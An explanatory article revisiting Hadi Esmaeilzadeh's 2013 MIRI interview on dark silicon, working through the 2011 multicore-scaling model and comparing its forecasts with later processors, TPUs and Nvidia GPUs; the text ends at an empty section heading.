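# Hadi Esmaeilzadeh's 2013 MIRI interview on dark silicon, and how its forecasts turned out

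## What Esmaeilzadeh told MIRI in 2013

Dark silicon is the fraction of a computer chip that must stay off because of power limits. If every part ran at full speed, the chip would produce more heat than its cooling could remove. Chip designers were using the term by 2009. That year Mike Muller, chief technology officer of the processor company ARM, warned that by 2020 engineers might be able to switch on only nine percent of the transistors they could build, according to Design & Reuse's *ARM CTO*. His warning came after four decades in which computers had become faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential rate.

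On 21 October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI more capable than humans, published an interview titled *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked the questions. Esmaeilzadeh had just become an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where he directed a laboratory for "alternative computing technologies". According to his Georgia Tech biography, he had earned his doctorate at the University of Washington under Doug Burger and Luis Ceze.

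His reputation rested largely on a paper that he, Burger and three colleagues had presented in June 2011 at the main conference on computer architecture. The New York Times profiled it that summer. His department at Washington posted a notice, *"Dark Silicon" in NY Times* (2011), quoting the newspaper's summary that 21 percent of an advanced chip's transistors would have to be dark as early as 2012, and as many as half within three more chip generations. The notice also quotes the computer architect Dave Patterson, who called the paper one of those "'If we don't innovate, we're all going to die' papers". Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues published a shorter version, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, in February 2013, and some of his answers to Muehlhauser follow it almost word for word.

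MIRI had reason to ask Esmaeilzadeh about future chips, because how much computation a given budget will buy in ten or twenty years bears on when powerful AI might arrive, and MIRI had no chip designers of its own. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser listed the conversation among those meant to teach the institute something strategically useful, and he counted the result as a small update on the prospects for Moore's law. It was one of 16 expert interviews from the second half of 2013, each of which took only a few hours of staff time.

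Muehlhauser had also been thinking about the subject already. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (July 2013), an essay on forecasting method, he used the speed of single processors as an example of a long trend that broke in 2004 for physical reasons. He argued that a forecaster could have seen the break coming by following the energy use of each computation instead of merely extending the trend. When a reader objected that this sounded like hindsight, the discussion turned to what the industry's own roadmaps had foreseen, and a researcher was soon reading through them for MIRI.

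### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the dark fraction

Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which Esmaeilzadeh said happens every 18 months. A transistor is a very small switch. In the type that microprocessors use, a voltage on one terminal, the gate, creates an electric field that controls the current between two others, the source and the drain. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) shows this type in cross-section.

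Doubling the number of switches would double the heat if nothing else changed. The reason it did not was a second regularity, Dennard scaling: power per transistor falls as fast as transistor area, so a fuller chip needs no more power. The rule goes back to Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

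capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance measures how much charge each switching has to move, and frequency is the number of clock ticks per second.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives about 1.4 as the typical scaling factor for one generation of shrinking. Lengths fall to 0.7 of their previous value, so area falls to about half and twice as many transistors fit in the same space. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, because the wires are shorter. Designers lower the voltage to 0.7 as well, and the smaller switches can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance, voltage squared and clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The new chip therefore has twice as many transistors and a clock 40 percent faster, but uses the same total power.

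Now suppose the voltage cannot fall, and the designers hold the frequency constant to save power. Only the capacitance improves, so power per transistor drops to 0.7 of its old value and a full chip needs 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the old power. If the power budget is fixed, only 1/1.4 of the chip can run, and about 29 percent must go dark. If the designers also use the faster clock, half the chip must go dark after a single generation.

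| Change over one generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage and frequency fixed | Voltage fixed, frequency rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Power of a full chip | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Dark share at the old power | none | about 29% | 50% |

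These are idealized cases, and the industry never followed the left-hand column exactly. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s for compatibility, and power per unit of area rose even when voltage fell, as the National Research Council notes. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues also acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that engineers had not followed the rules completely, though for 30 years designers could count on better transistors to rescue their projects.

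Leakage ended Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below it. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered, by roughly ten times for every tenth of a volt. While thresholds were high, the leakage was too small to matter. But the supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so the two had to be lowered together, and at a supply of around one volt, leakage had become a significant part of the chip's total power. The insulating layer under the gate had also become so thin that it could hardly shrink further. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues date the end of Dennard scaling to the 90 nm process node (a node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres). After that, transistors kept shrinking at the old pace, but their power no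 longer fell as quickly as before.

In Esmaeilzadeh's definition, a fraction of the chip is off "at all times", but the same transistors need not always be off. A chip can switch off one block and turn on another, as long as the total stays within the budget. In the 2013 article, he and his co-authors thought manufacturers were more likely to sell smaller chips than large ones that were half idle. The dark fraction is therefore best read as a measure of how many of each new generation's extra transistors a designer cannot use to make the chip faster.

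### From paper towels to nervous tissue

Muehlhauser first asked what dark silicon is and why it threatens the growth of computing performance. Esmaeilzadeh began by contrasting computing, which he called "an industry of new possibilities," with paper towels, an industry of replacement. He said people buy new computers because they are better than the old ones, whereas they buy paper towels because they have run out.

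The new possibilities depended on cheap computation. By his figures, the capacity to execute a million instructions per second cost about $5,000 in 1971 and 4 cents in 2013. The cost fell by a factor of 125,000, halving every two and a half years on average, which is much slower than the 18 months he gave for transistors to double. He described a loop in which better chips make new products possible, and sales of those products pay for the next, more expensive generation of manufacturing. More transistors benefit the buyer only if architects can turn them into performance, which requires being able to power them.

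Until about 2004, architects did this by making a single processor core faster and more elaborate, with larger on-chip memories and better circuits for predicting what a program would do next. These refinements increased power use faster than performance, which was tolerable only while Dennard scaling offset the extra power. Esmaeilzadeh said the change came in 2004, when Intel gave up on a next-generation single-core design and made multicore scaling its main strategy. Multicore scaling raises performance by putting more cores on each new generation of chip, with each core simpler or slower than it might have been. He said many people expected chips to have thousands of cores.

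He and his colleagues had tested that expectation and concluded that it would fail even on generous assumptions. The power budget limits how many cores can run at once, and most programs have parts that cannot run in parallel, so each extra core adds less speed. Over ten years, they projected a speedup of 7.9 times on optimistic assumptions and 3.7 times on conservative ones. The "24x" shortfall he mentioned to MIRI is the difference between the optimistic figure and the 32 times that five doublings would have given.

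Esmaeilzadeh predicted that in under ten years, over half of a chip "may be dark". He concluded that if the extra transistors in a new generation bring no benefit, nobody can justify the cost of developing it, and the industry may stop shrinking transistors "not because of the physical limitations, but because of the economics". He said Moore's law might then stop or slow down significantly, and computing might become one more industry of replacement.

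This last step deserves less confidence than the ones before it. The paper's model computed speedups, core counts and dark fractions for a chip of fixed size and power, but did not include prices, development costs or what customers would pay for. It is reasonable to guess that buyers would lose interest in chips that barely improve, but this guess ignores the possibility that they would pay for something other than faster general-purpose processors. Muehlhauser moved further from the model by asking about the trend in "computations per dollar", a quantity it does not include, and Esmaeilzadeh did not challenge the phrase.

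Asked how the industry had reacted, he first said that the study had been cited more than 200 times in about two years, though citations don't necessarily show agreement. He acknowledged that some people in industry and academia found its conclusions too pessimistic. In response, he said that device physicists had confirmed to him that the problem at the transistor level was "very dire", and that real chips had done worse than the projections in his group's preliminary measurements, for which he gave no numbers. He added, "I think time will tell us how optimistic or pessimistic our study was."

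Muehlhauser also asked whether the next reports of the ITRS, the chip industry's joint technology roadmap, would take the analysis into account. Esmaeilzadeh doubted that the ITRS could use it, though his paper had drawn its optimistic case from ITRS projections. The ITRS dissolved in 2015 (Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues, 2025). The roadmap's record gives his view some support. MIRI's researcher, whose findings appeared under the heading *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, found that engineers had known about leakage long before it became critical. Robert Dennard's 1974 paper mentions it. Yet ITRS tables up to 2005 showed clock frequencies rising by about 17 percent a year, and only the 2007 edition cut this to about 8 percent, naming the limit on power among the reasons. The roadmap's editors described such figures as targets, so the figures are weak evidence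 of what anyone believed. When the researcher wrote to ask Dennard whether the earlier numbers had been wishful, he declined to judge but said that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

Esmaeilzadeh saw two promising ways forward. One was approximate computing, which accepts small errors in results in exchange for speed or lower energy use. Designers had long traded speed against energy, and he wanted them to trade accuracy too. He argued that plenty of software can tolerate small errors, since sensor data is noisy anyway and a web search has many acceptable answers. He also said that one billion-dollar company "makes profit by making your pictures worse". His group had worked out how a conventional processor could support such trade-offs, and had designed "neural processing units" that replace a heavily used part of a program with a small neural network.

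The other was specialization. A circuit built for a single task can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a general-purpose processor running the same task in software; Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite a measured thousandfold difference. Nobody could design such circuits for every program, because programs change too quickly. He therefore favoured programmable accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that serve a restricted class of work but can still run new software within it. His examples were graphics processors (GPUs) and FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. The 2011 model had included GPU-like chips, which also fell short. But it had tested them on a general collection of parallel programs, and in the interview he was thinking of narrower work.

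Muehlhauser noticed that all the forecasts carried the same condition, "without a breakthrough in process technology or microarchitecture", and asked how likely a breakthrough was. Esmaeilzadeh gave no probability. He said he had been careful because he believed in creativity, that he had seen no technology ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing, and that going from a laboratory prototype to mass production takes a long time. Neither man said how large an advance would count as a breakthrough, which makes the forecasts harder to check.

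The last question was about the main technology after silicon. Esmaeilzadeh said he personally hoped to see biological nervous tissue used for general-purpose computing, and he found hybrids of analog and digital hardware "extremely enticing". The 2013 article lists "bio-integration" among the directions that would take even longer than the others to reach products.

### Claims that later events can test

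He hedged much of this with "may", but several of the claims are definite enough to check:

- More than half of a chip may be dark before late 2023.
- Adding cores with each generation cannot sustain the historical growth in the performance of general-purpose processors.
- The shrinking of transistors may stop or slow markedly, and for economic reasons before physical ones.
- Without new avenues, computing may become an industry in which people buy machines only to replace old ones.
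- Approximate computing and specialized, programmable accelerators have the potential to deliver large gains in efficiency.

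## The multicore forecast and what general-purpose processors did

Most of the numbers Esmaeilzadeh gave MIRI came from a model that he and his co-authors had built two years earlier. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) examined whether processors in 2024 would have 32 times the performance of those from 2008, the gain expected if performance doubled with each of five chip generations. The model started from a quad-core Intel Nehalem processor at 45 nm, whose four cores occupied 111 mm² and used 125 W, excluding the larger caches (memory on the chip itself). It kept that area and power fixed and calculated how much faster a chip could become over five shrinks, ending at 8 nm.

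### How the model works

The first input to the forecast was a pair of transistor projections. Under the optimistic one, from the 2010 edition of the ITRS, a core at 8 nm would run 3.85 times as fast as at 45 nm on 12 percent of the power. Under the conservative one, from the circuit researcher Shekhar Borkar, the same core would run only 1.34 times as fast on 22 percent of the power. Both assumed that the area of a core would halve with each generation.

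Next they worked out how good a single core can be. They took 20 Intel and AMD processors at 45 nm and scored each core on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs. Then they fitted one curve for the least power that buys a given score q, and another for the least area:

P(q) = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301 (watts)

A(q) = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393 (mm²)

On these curves, power rises faster than performance. Doubling the score from 20 to 40 triples the power, from about 10 W to about 30 W. To get curves for later generations, Esmaeilzadeh and his coauthors rescaled the 45 nm ones with the transistor projections. They therefore assumed that only better transistors would make cores more efficient than the best 45 nm designs.

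The third ingredient was Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a program which cannot run in parallel limits the speedup from more cores. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, N cores give a speedup of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 95 percent parallel runs about 15 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, and at most 20 times as fast on any number of cores. Earlier researchers had combined this law with a limit on chip area. Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors added a separate limit on power, so the number of cores is the smaller of the area limit, 111/A(q), and the power limit, 125/P(q). A more detailed version of the model also accounted for caches and the time cores spend waiting on memory.

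Finally, they searched for the best chip by trying 100 core designs along the curves in eight layouts, which ranged from a few large cores to many small GPU-like ones. For each of 12 programs from PARSEC, a collection of parallel software, they added cores one at a time until they ran out of area or power, or until another core no longer helped. They counted any leftover core area as dark.

That last step makes the model's dark fraction broader than the definition Esmaeilzadeh gave MIRI, which mentions only power. If a program could not use more cores, the model counted the area they would have filled as dark, even when the chip had power left.

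### A worked example

The paper projects how a core from an Intel Core 2 Duo would change as transistors shrink. At 45 nm, the core ran at 3.06 GHz, used 15.63 W and occupied 22.30 mm². Under ITRS scaling, the same core at 8 nm would run at 11.78 GHz, use 1.88 W and occupy 0.71 mm². The chip's area budget would then fit about 156 cores, but its power budget would run only about 67, leaving about 57 percent of the core area dark.

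| One Core 2 Duo core | 45 nm | 8 nm, ITRS | 8 nm, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.06 GHz | 11.78 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| Power | 15.63 W | 1.88 W | 3.4 W |
| Area | 22.30 mm² | 0.71 mm² | 0.71 mm² |
| Cores that fit in 111 mm² | 5 | 156 | 156 |
| Cores that 125 W can run | 8 | 67 | 36 |
| Dark share | none | 57% | 77% |

The authors gave the ITRS version of this example; the conservative column is calculated the same way from their other set of factors. At 45 nm the chip runs out of area first. By 8 nm it runs out of power long before area, even with the ITRS figures, which the authors thought "much too optimistic".

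### What the authors concluded from it

Over the 12 programs, the best designs averaged speedups of 7.9 times with ITRS scaling and 3.7 times with conservative scaling, the figures Esmaeilzadeh later quoted to MIRI. The "24x" gap is the difference between the historical trend's 32-times speedup and 7.9, so chips would end up about 4 times slower than the trend, not 24 times. In the 2013 article, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also give a "28-fold" gap for the conservative case, where the ratio is just under 9.

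The optimistic case's 7.9-fold gain is given as 23 percent a year in the interview but 16 percent a year in the 2011 paper, because the timetables differ. The 2011 rate follows the ITRS, which dated 45 nm to 2010 and 8 nm to 2024, so the gain takes 14 years. The 2013 article put both the optimistic and conservative cases on Borkar's timetable, which ran from 2008 to 2018, so the same gain takes ten years. The optimistic case in the interview therefore combined the ITRS transistor projections with a schedule that reached 8 nm six years earlier than the ITRS did. The conservative rate is 14 percent a year in both papers.

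Limited parallelism also held back performance, and the 2013 article calls it "the primary contributor" to the performance gap. Even with a power budget of up to 500 W, eight of the 12 programs gained no more than tenfold, because they had too little parallel work. With every program made 99 percent parallel and the budget kept at 125 W, most reached only about 15-fold under ITRS scaling. The article also reports that the ideal ITRS chip at 8 nm would have 442 cores, but that 35 cores would deliver 90 percent of its speedup. More power alone would therefore not have sustained multicore scaling for this kind of software, although programs more than 99 percent parallel would have kept gaining.

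The 2011 paper ended with the much bolder warning that if the industry stayed on the multicore path, it might hit a "transistor utility economics" wall in as few as three to five years, and that Moore's law might then end.

### Objections and replies

The first prominent reactions mostly agreed with the diagnosis. William Dally, chief scientist at the GPU maker Nvidia, said that taking old processor designs and scaling them "won't work anymore", according to Innovation Toronto's *Tiny Chips Use Outsize Power*, a partial repost of the New York Times article. Patterson's remark about the need to innovate was similar. In *Is Dark Silicon Real?*, a commentary introducing the 2013 article, Bose called the work a landmark but noted that chip researchers had known about the "power wall" for over a decade.

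Five months after the paper, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) of Purdue University challenged it in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. They argued that designers should run all the cores slowly instead of running a few quickly and leaving the rest off. A fast clock doesn't help a core that is waiting for data from memory, because the wait takes the same number of nanoseconds at any clock speed. Slowing the clock therefore reduces performance by less than it reduces power, and the power saved can run more cores, whose waits overlap.

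They tested this in simulations with the same conservative transistor projections. At 11 nm, the power budget could run either 16 cores at 4.16 GHz, with the other cores dark, or 64 cores at 0.89 GHz. The 64 slower cores performed 81 percent better on programs that use memory heavily and about the same on programs that mostly compute. Because very slow cores would make each database user wait longer, they proposed a middle speed for databases, which handled 29 percent more work than the 16-core option while keeping response times within 10 percent of that option's.

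The 2013 article does not cite the work of Bin Sohail and colleagues, but it repeats a relevant argument from 2011, that lowering the clock without lowering the voltage gives an inefficient design. Bin Sohail and colleagues had already accepted this for as long as voltage could still fall. The argument does not refute their case, which was about what to do once voltage could fall no further. Their result is still narrower than their title suggests. Slow cores performed well below a chip with unlimited power, so performance growth was still lost even if no silicon was dark. The simulations also let the number of memory channels grow from 1 to 16, and without enough bandwidth the extra cores would have waited for data.

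Another objection is that servers have plenty of parallel work because they handle many unrelated requests at once. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues conceded in 2013 that they had not studied servers directly. They replied that requests compete for caches, memory, storage and network connections, which makes some of the work serial, and that dark silicon would appear wherever effective parallelism fell below 99 percent. They left the question of how much serialization this competition causes for future study. They also cited a separate forecast of dark silicon in servers by Nikos Hardavellas and others, who attributed it to limits on power and memory bandwidth. Hardavellas (2012) proposed using the dark area for a "sea of specialized cores", with each program switching on only the cores that suited it. A commentary in Electronic Design made the similar point that designers would turn transistors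 off on purpose.

*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) accused the 2011 paper of confusing the physical limits of semiconductors with Amdahl's law and of declaring parallelism dead too early. The first charge is half right, because the 2011 paper's headline dark fraction does mix the two causes, and most readers saw only that figure. But the researchers had also varied power and parallelism in separate experiments and reported both. In 2023 the 2011 paper was reprinted in an anniversary volume of 98 papers, each with a retrospective by its authors, chosen from the 1,077 presented at the conference between 1996 and 2020. The editors told SIGARCH, the professional group for computer architects, that they had looked for significant and memorable papers and had not tried to pick the best.

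### Clock speeds and transistors up to 2026

AMD's newest server processor, the EPYC 9006 (code-named Venice), is a good test of the forecast. It is the first 2 nm server chip in the x86 family, the line of processors that Intel and AMD both sell, though the full range will not ship until 2027 (Amir, 2026, *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*).

The conservative projection of 4.1 GHz was close to the clock speeds processors reached, while the ITRS projection of 11.8 GHz was far too high. Heat has held processors to around 4 GHz in practice, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). AMD's target for Venice is up to 5.0 GHz with 96 cores working, according to *AMD发布第六代 EPYC Venice CPU* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is a little above the conservative projection and less than half the ITRS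 one. The ITRS projection was so high partly because Esmaeilzadeh and his coauthors assumed that clock speeds would rise in step with the faster transistors the roadmap projected. On that assumption, the Core 2 Duo core would have passed 7 GHz in 2015. The ITRS ended that year, and the IEEE has since published a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

Both projections have been wrong about transistor density. IT之家 reports that the 2 nm process from TSMC, which manufactures Venice, cuts power by 25 to 30 percent at the same performance but fits at most 15 percent more transistors into the same area. The 2011 paper's voltage and capacitance factors allow a direct comparison with that power reduction at constant speed.

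| Change over one generation, speed unchanged | ITRS | Conservative | TSMC 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | × 2 | × 2 | up to × 1.15 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 0.70–0.75 |
| Power of a full chip | × 1 | × 1.4 | about × 0.81–0.86 |

Borkar's estimate of the power savings has held up well for this generation. But dark silicon grows only when density rises faster than power per transistor falls, and here density rose more slowly. A chip of the same size, full of the new transistors and running at the old speed, would use less power than its predecessor, so this shrink doesn't require any more of the chip to go dark. We can't tell from one generation how much dark area had built up before it, and the amount depends heavily on the chosen speed. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) describes chips that switch off idle blocks and chips that run blocks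 below their maximum voltage. A processor that runs every core at a modest clock speed has no dark cores, even if it could not run them all at top speed. This makes the forecast of "more than 50%" hard to score, and brings real chips closer to the slow silicon of the Purdue paper.

### More cores on bigger chips

Core counts kept rising well past the date of the predicted wall. In 2016 Intel was selling the 72-core Xeon Phi 7290F (Torrellas, *Toward Extreme-Scale Processor Chips*, 2016). AMD's top Venice processor has 256 cores, up from 192 in the previous generation (TechSpot, *AMD's Zen 6 Epyc chip packs 256 cores*, 2026). The increase from Nehalem's four cores to 256 is six doublings in 18 years, or one every three years. That is about the pace of the target tested in the 2011 paper, which was five doublings between 2008 and 2024. Hennessy (2020), who wrote the field's standard textbook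 with Patterson, dated the "multicore era" to 2005–2017 in slides for a talk, but for servers 2017 now looks too early an end date.

Manufacturers managed this by dropping limits that the model had held fixed. The first was area. AMD builds Venice from chiplets, small separate chips joined in one package, instead of one large piece of silicon. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD's Zen 6 EPYC Venice Pictured as a 256-Core Monster*, counts 32 cores on each compute chiplet, so a 256-core Venice has eight. Two more chips, made on an older 6 nm process, handle input and output. The whole package holds 203 billion transistors. Such chips are also expensive. TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026) lists the 256-core model at $14,904, though AMD had not made its prices final.

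Power budgets grew too, at least for the largest chips. The Xeon Phi had a budget of 260 W, twice the 130 W of the whole Nehalem processor. *Trends in Processor Architecture* shows that budgets had been flat or falling since the early 2000s, so it was reasonable to hold power constant in the 2011 forecast. Even with higher budgets, power remained limited. In a white paper on Venice, AMD (2026) lists the power available to each rack of servers among the main constraints on its customers. The step from 192 to 256 cores is consistent with that constraint, because a third more cores, each using 25 to 30 percent less power, need about the same total as before or slightly less.

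Core designs also improved. AMD promises up to 1.7 times the speed on AI work with a third more cores, which implies close to 30 percent more speed per core. That is a manufacturer's best case, and some of the gain comes from better transistors, but the model included no improvement in core design.

### Did performance fall short?

For ordinary software, it did. A blog post by the chip-design software company Cadence gives growth rates from a well-known chart by Hennessy and Patterson. Processor performance grew by 23 percent a year after Dennard scaling ended, then by only 12 percent a year once Amdahl's law became the limit. The second rate is slightly below the conservative forecast of 14 percent, though the chart uses general benchmarks that are less parallel than PARSEC.

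Servers are harder to compare with Nehalem, because AMD charts the throughput of Venice against earlier EPYC processors, a line that began only in 2017. Core counts allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a Venice core were no faster than a Nehalem core, which surely understates it. Amdahl's law then gives these speedups for 256 cores over four:

| Share of the work that runs in parallel | Speedup over a quad-core chip |
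|---|---|
| 95% | 5.4 times |
| 99% | 19 times |
| 100% | 64 times |

A single program that is 95 percent parallel gains less from all those cores than the optimistic forecast predicted for 2018. Faster cores would raise the figure, but it would probably still fall short of 32 times. A cloud company that rents out the cores to many customers gets a gain near the bottom row, at twice the 32-fold target, although on a far larger chip and eight years after the forecast's ten-year period ended. The cores do compete for shared resources, as predicted, and AMD has added a lot of memory bandwidth and cache to reduce the problem. Venice has 16 memory channels and up to 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, eight times the model's starting figure. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* also lists up to 1,024 MB of cache.

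## GPUs and AI accelerators since the interview

The 2011 model projected even smaller gains for chips built like GPUs than for ordinary processors. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modeled a GPU as many small cores with little cache, each switching among many threads (separate streams of instructions) while it waits for data. For such chips at 8 nm, the model projected an average speedup on the PARSEC programs of 2.4 times with conservative scaling and 2.7 times with ITRS scaling. Even the best program sped up only about 11 times.

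The model's best GPU-like designs typically had fewer than 256 cores, but Nvidia's Fermi GPU already had 512. The paper explains that the power of real GPUs had been rising slightly, whereas the model held it constant, and that Nvidia had presumably designed Fermi for graphics. When the researchers applied their method to ray tracing, a graphics technique that follows the paths of light through a scene, the best 8 nm chip had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent of it was dark. By coincidence, Nvidia later sold an 8 nm graphics card with 4,864 of what it calls cores, according to CG Channel's *Nvidia launches the GeForce RTX 3060 Ti*.

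The forecast for GPUs therefore depended on whether people would want to run programs that were more than 99 percent parallel, the kind that could keep gaining from extra cores. The 2011 paper notes that its model left out the specialized arithmetic units on real GPUs. AI created a large market for very parallel work and gave chipmakers a reason to fill chips with these units.

### Why neural networks were an exception

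A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices gives n² results, each a sum of n products, and no result depends on another. With n = 4,096, a chip could work on nearly 17 million results at once, so Amdahl's law hardly matters. Memory is also less of an obstacle, because each input number is used in 4,096 multiplications and the chip can reuse it many times after loading it once.

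Neural networks also tolerate rounding errors. Each result is the sum of thousands of products, so small errors partly cancel, and often it only matters which final output is largest. Designers can therefore use low-precision numbers, which need much smaller circuits.

### Specialized chips

Google began designing its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2013, the year of the interview. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company had calculated its data centres would have to double their computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's engineers designed, built and installed the chip within 15 months. David Patterson, who had joked about the dark silicon paper in 2011, co-wrote the TPU paper.

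The TPU contains a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay in the grid while the data moves from each unit to its neighbour. This saves energy, because reading a large on-chip memory uses much more than the arithmetic does. The chip has no caches and no circuits for predicting what a program will do next, and control logic takes up only 2 percent of its area.

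Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95 percent of Google's demand for inference (running trained networks). Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel server processor of the same period and 15 times as fast as one chip of Nvidia's K80, a GPU card. Its performance per watt was 41 to 83 times the processor's and 25 to 29 times the GPU's. Those figures exclude the host server's power; including it reduces them to 17 to 34 times the processor's and 14 to 16 times the GPU's.

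Part of the TPU's lead over the K80 GPU came from response deadlines. One service had to answer within 7 milliseconds, and under that limit the K80 reached only 37 percent of its top throughput, while the TPU reached 80 percent. The TPU also had idle silicon, averaging about 21 trillion operations per second out of a possible 92 trillion. This was mainly because four of the six networks had to wait for weights to arrive from memory, not because the chip lacked power.

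Nvidia responded by adding matrix units, called Tensor Cores, to its programmable GPUs. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) explains that they reduce the share of energy spent on overhead. In a 45 nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead is only about a quarter of the energy used for useful work. According to Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally said this meant GPUs could be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while staying programmable. Nvidia has an interest in that claim, but the energy figures make it plausible for matrix work.

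Esmaeilzadeh's other example of a programmable accelerator was the FPGA. Doug Burger, his former adviser and co-author, worked on a Microsoft project that put FPGAs into data-centre servers and used them to rank Bing search results. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) cites the 2014 paper on that project as an early case of accelerators in data centres. The flexibility of FPGAs makes them slower, and the projections in *The Accelerator Wall* assume 400 MHz for FPGAs and 1,500 MHz for GPUs.

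### From neural processing units to 4-bit numbers

The approximate computing that Esmaeilzadeh described to MIRI started from ordinary programs. In *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs*, Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues (2012) had the compiler replace part of a program with a call to a neural processing unit (NPU), a unit attached to the processor that ran a network trained to imitate that part. Moreau, Wyse and colleagues (2015), including Esmaeilzadeh, built an NPU on an off-the-shelf FPGA and reported a 3.8-fold speedup and a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency. St. Amant, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2014) tried analog circuits for the same purpose in *General-Purpose Code Acceleration with Limited-Precision Analog Computation*.

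These gains were worthwhile, but much smaller than the TPU's. Programmers had to find code that could tolerate errors, and Amdahl's law limited the gain from speeding up only that part. AI companies didn't have to convert any code, because their programs were already neural networks. Phone and laptop makers now advertise "NPUs" too, but these run programs written as neural networks rather than converted code.

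Using shorter numbers became the dominant form of approximation. A multiplier's area and energy grow roughly with the square of the number's length, and shorter numbers also take less time to move from memory. According to figures that Jouppi and colleagues cite, multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia's A100, a 400 W GPU, performs 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit, according to slides from an ACM talk.

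A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so designers give each short group of numbers a shared scale factor that fits those values to the group's range. Dally describes an experimental Nvidia chip that uses this method and reaches 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. It achieves this efficiency at 0.46 volts, less than half its maximum voltage, so it is another example of saving power by running silicon slowly instead of switching it off.

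### Two GPUs compared

The K80, from the generation after Fermi, is a good baseline because Google published its area, power and speed. The comparison is with Rubin, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU of 2026, which joins two compute chips of roughly 800 mm² each, the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* says Nvidia did not disclose Rubin's power at launch. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* reports about 1.8 kW in an efficient mode and 2.3 kW in a fast one. The speeds below are peak rates, with the K80 at its highest clock.

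| | K80, one chip | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 28 nm | 3 nm | |
| Silicon area | 561 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | about 3 |
| Power budget | 150 W | 1,800–2,300 W | 12–15 |
| 32-bit operations per second, general units | 4.35 trillion | 130 trillion | 30 |
| The same, per watt | 0.029 trillion | 0.057–0.072 trillion | 2–2.5 |

At equal precision Rubin does 30 times the work of the K80, but mostly by using more power. Its work per watt is only 2 to 2.5 times the K80's. This understates the progress somewhat, because Nvidia sized Rubin's power budget for its Tensor Cores, which this comparison excludes. They can do 32-bit matrix work at 400 trillion operations per second, and by that measure the gain per watt is six- to eightfold.

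Heat per square millimetre has risen four- to fivefold, and removing it requires liquid cooling. The 2011 model assumed fixed area and power, so it could not have predicted a chip like this.

With 4-bit numbers, Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion operations per second, about 8,000 times the K80's 32-bit rate. When both chips use their general units at 32 bits, Rubin is only 30 times faster. The other factor of about 270 comes from matrix units and shorter numbers, which don't help a program that needs neither.

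Specializing so narrowly can slow a chip down on other number formats. Rubin performs only 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, the format of the first TPU, according to Tom's Hardware. That is well under half the rate of the older A100. Nvidia used the silicon for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic instead. A company whose software relies on 8-bit integers would lose speed by upgrading from the A100 to Rubin.

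### Where the gain came from

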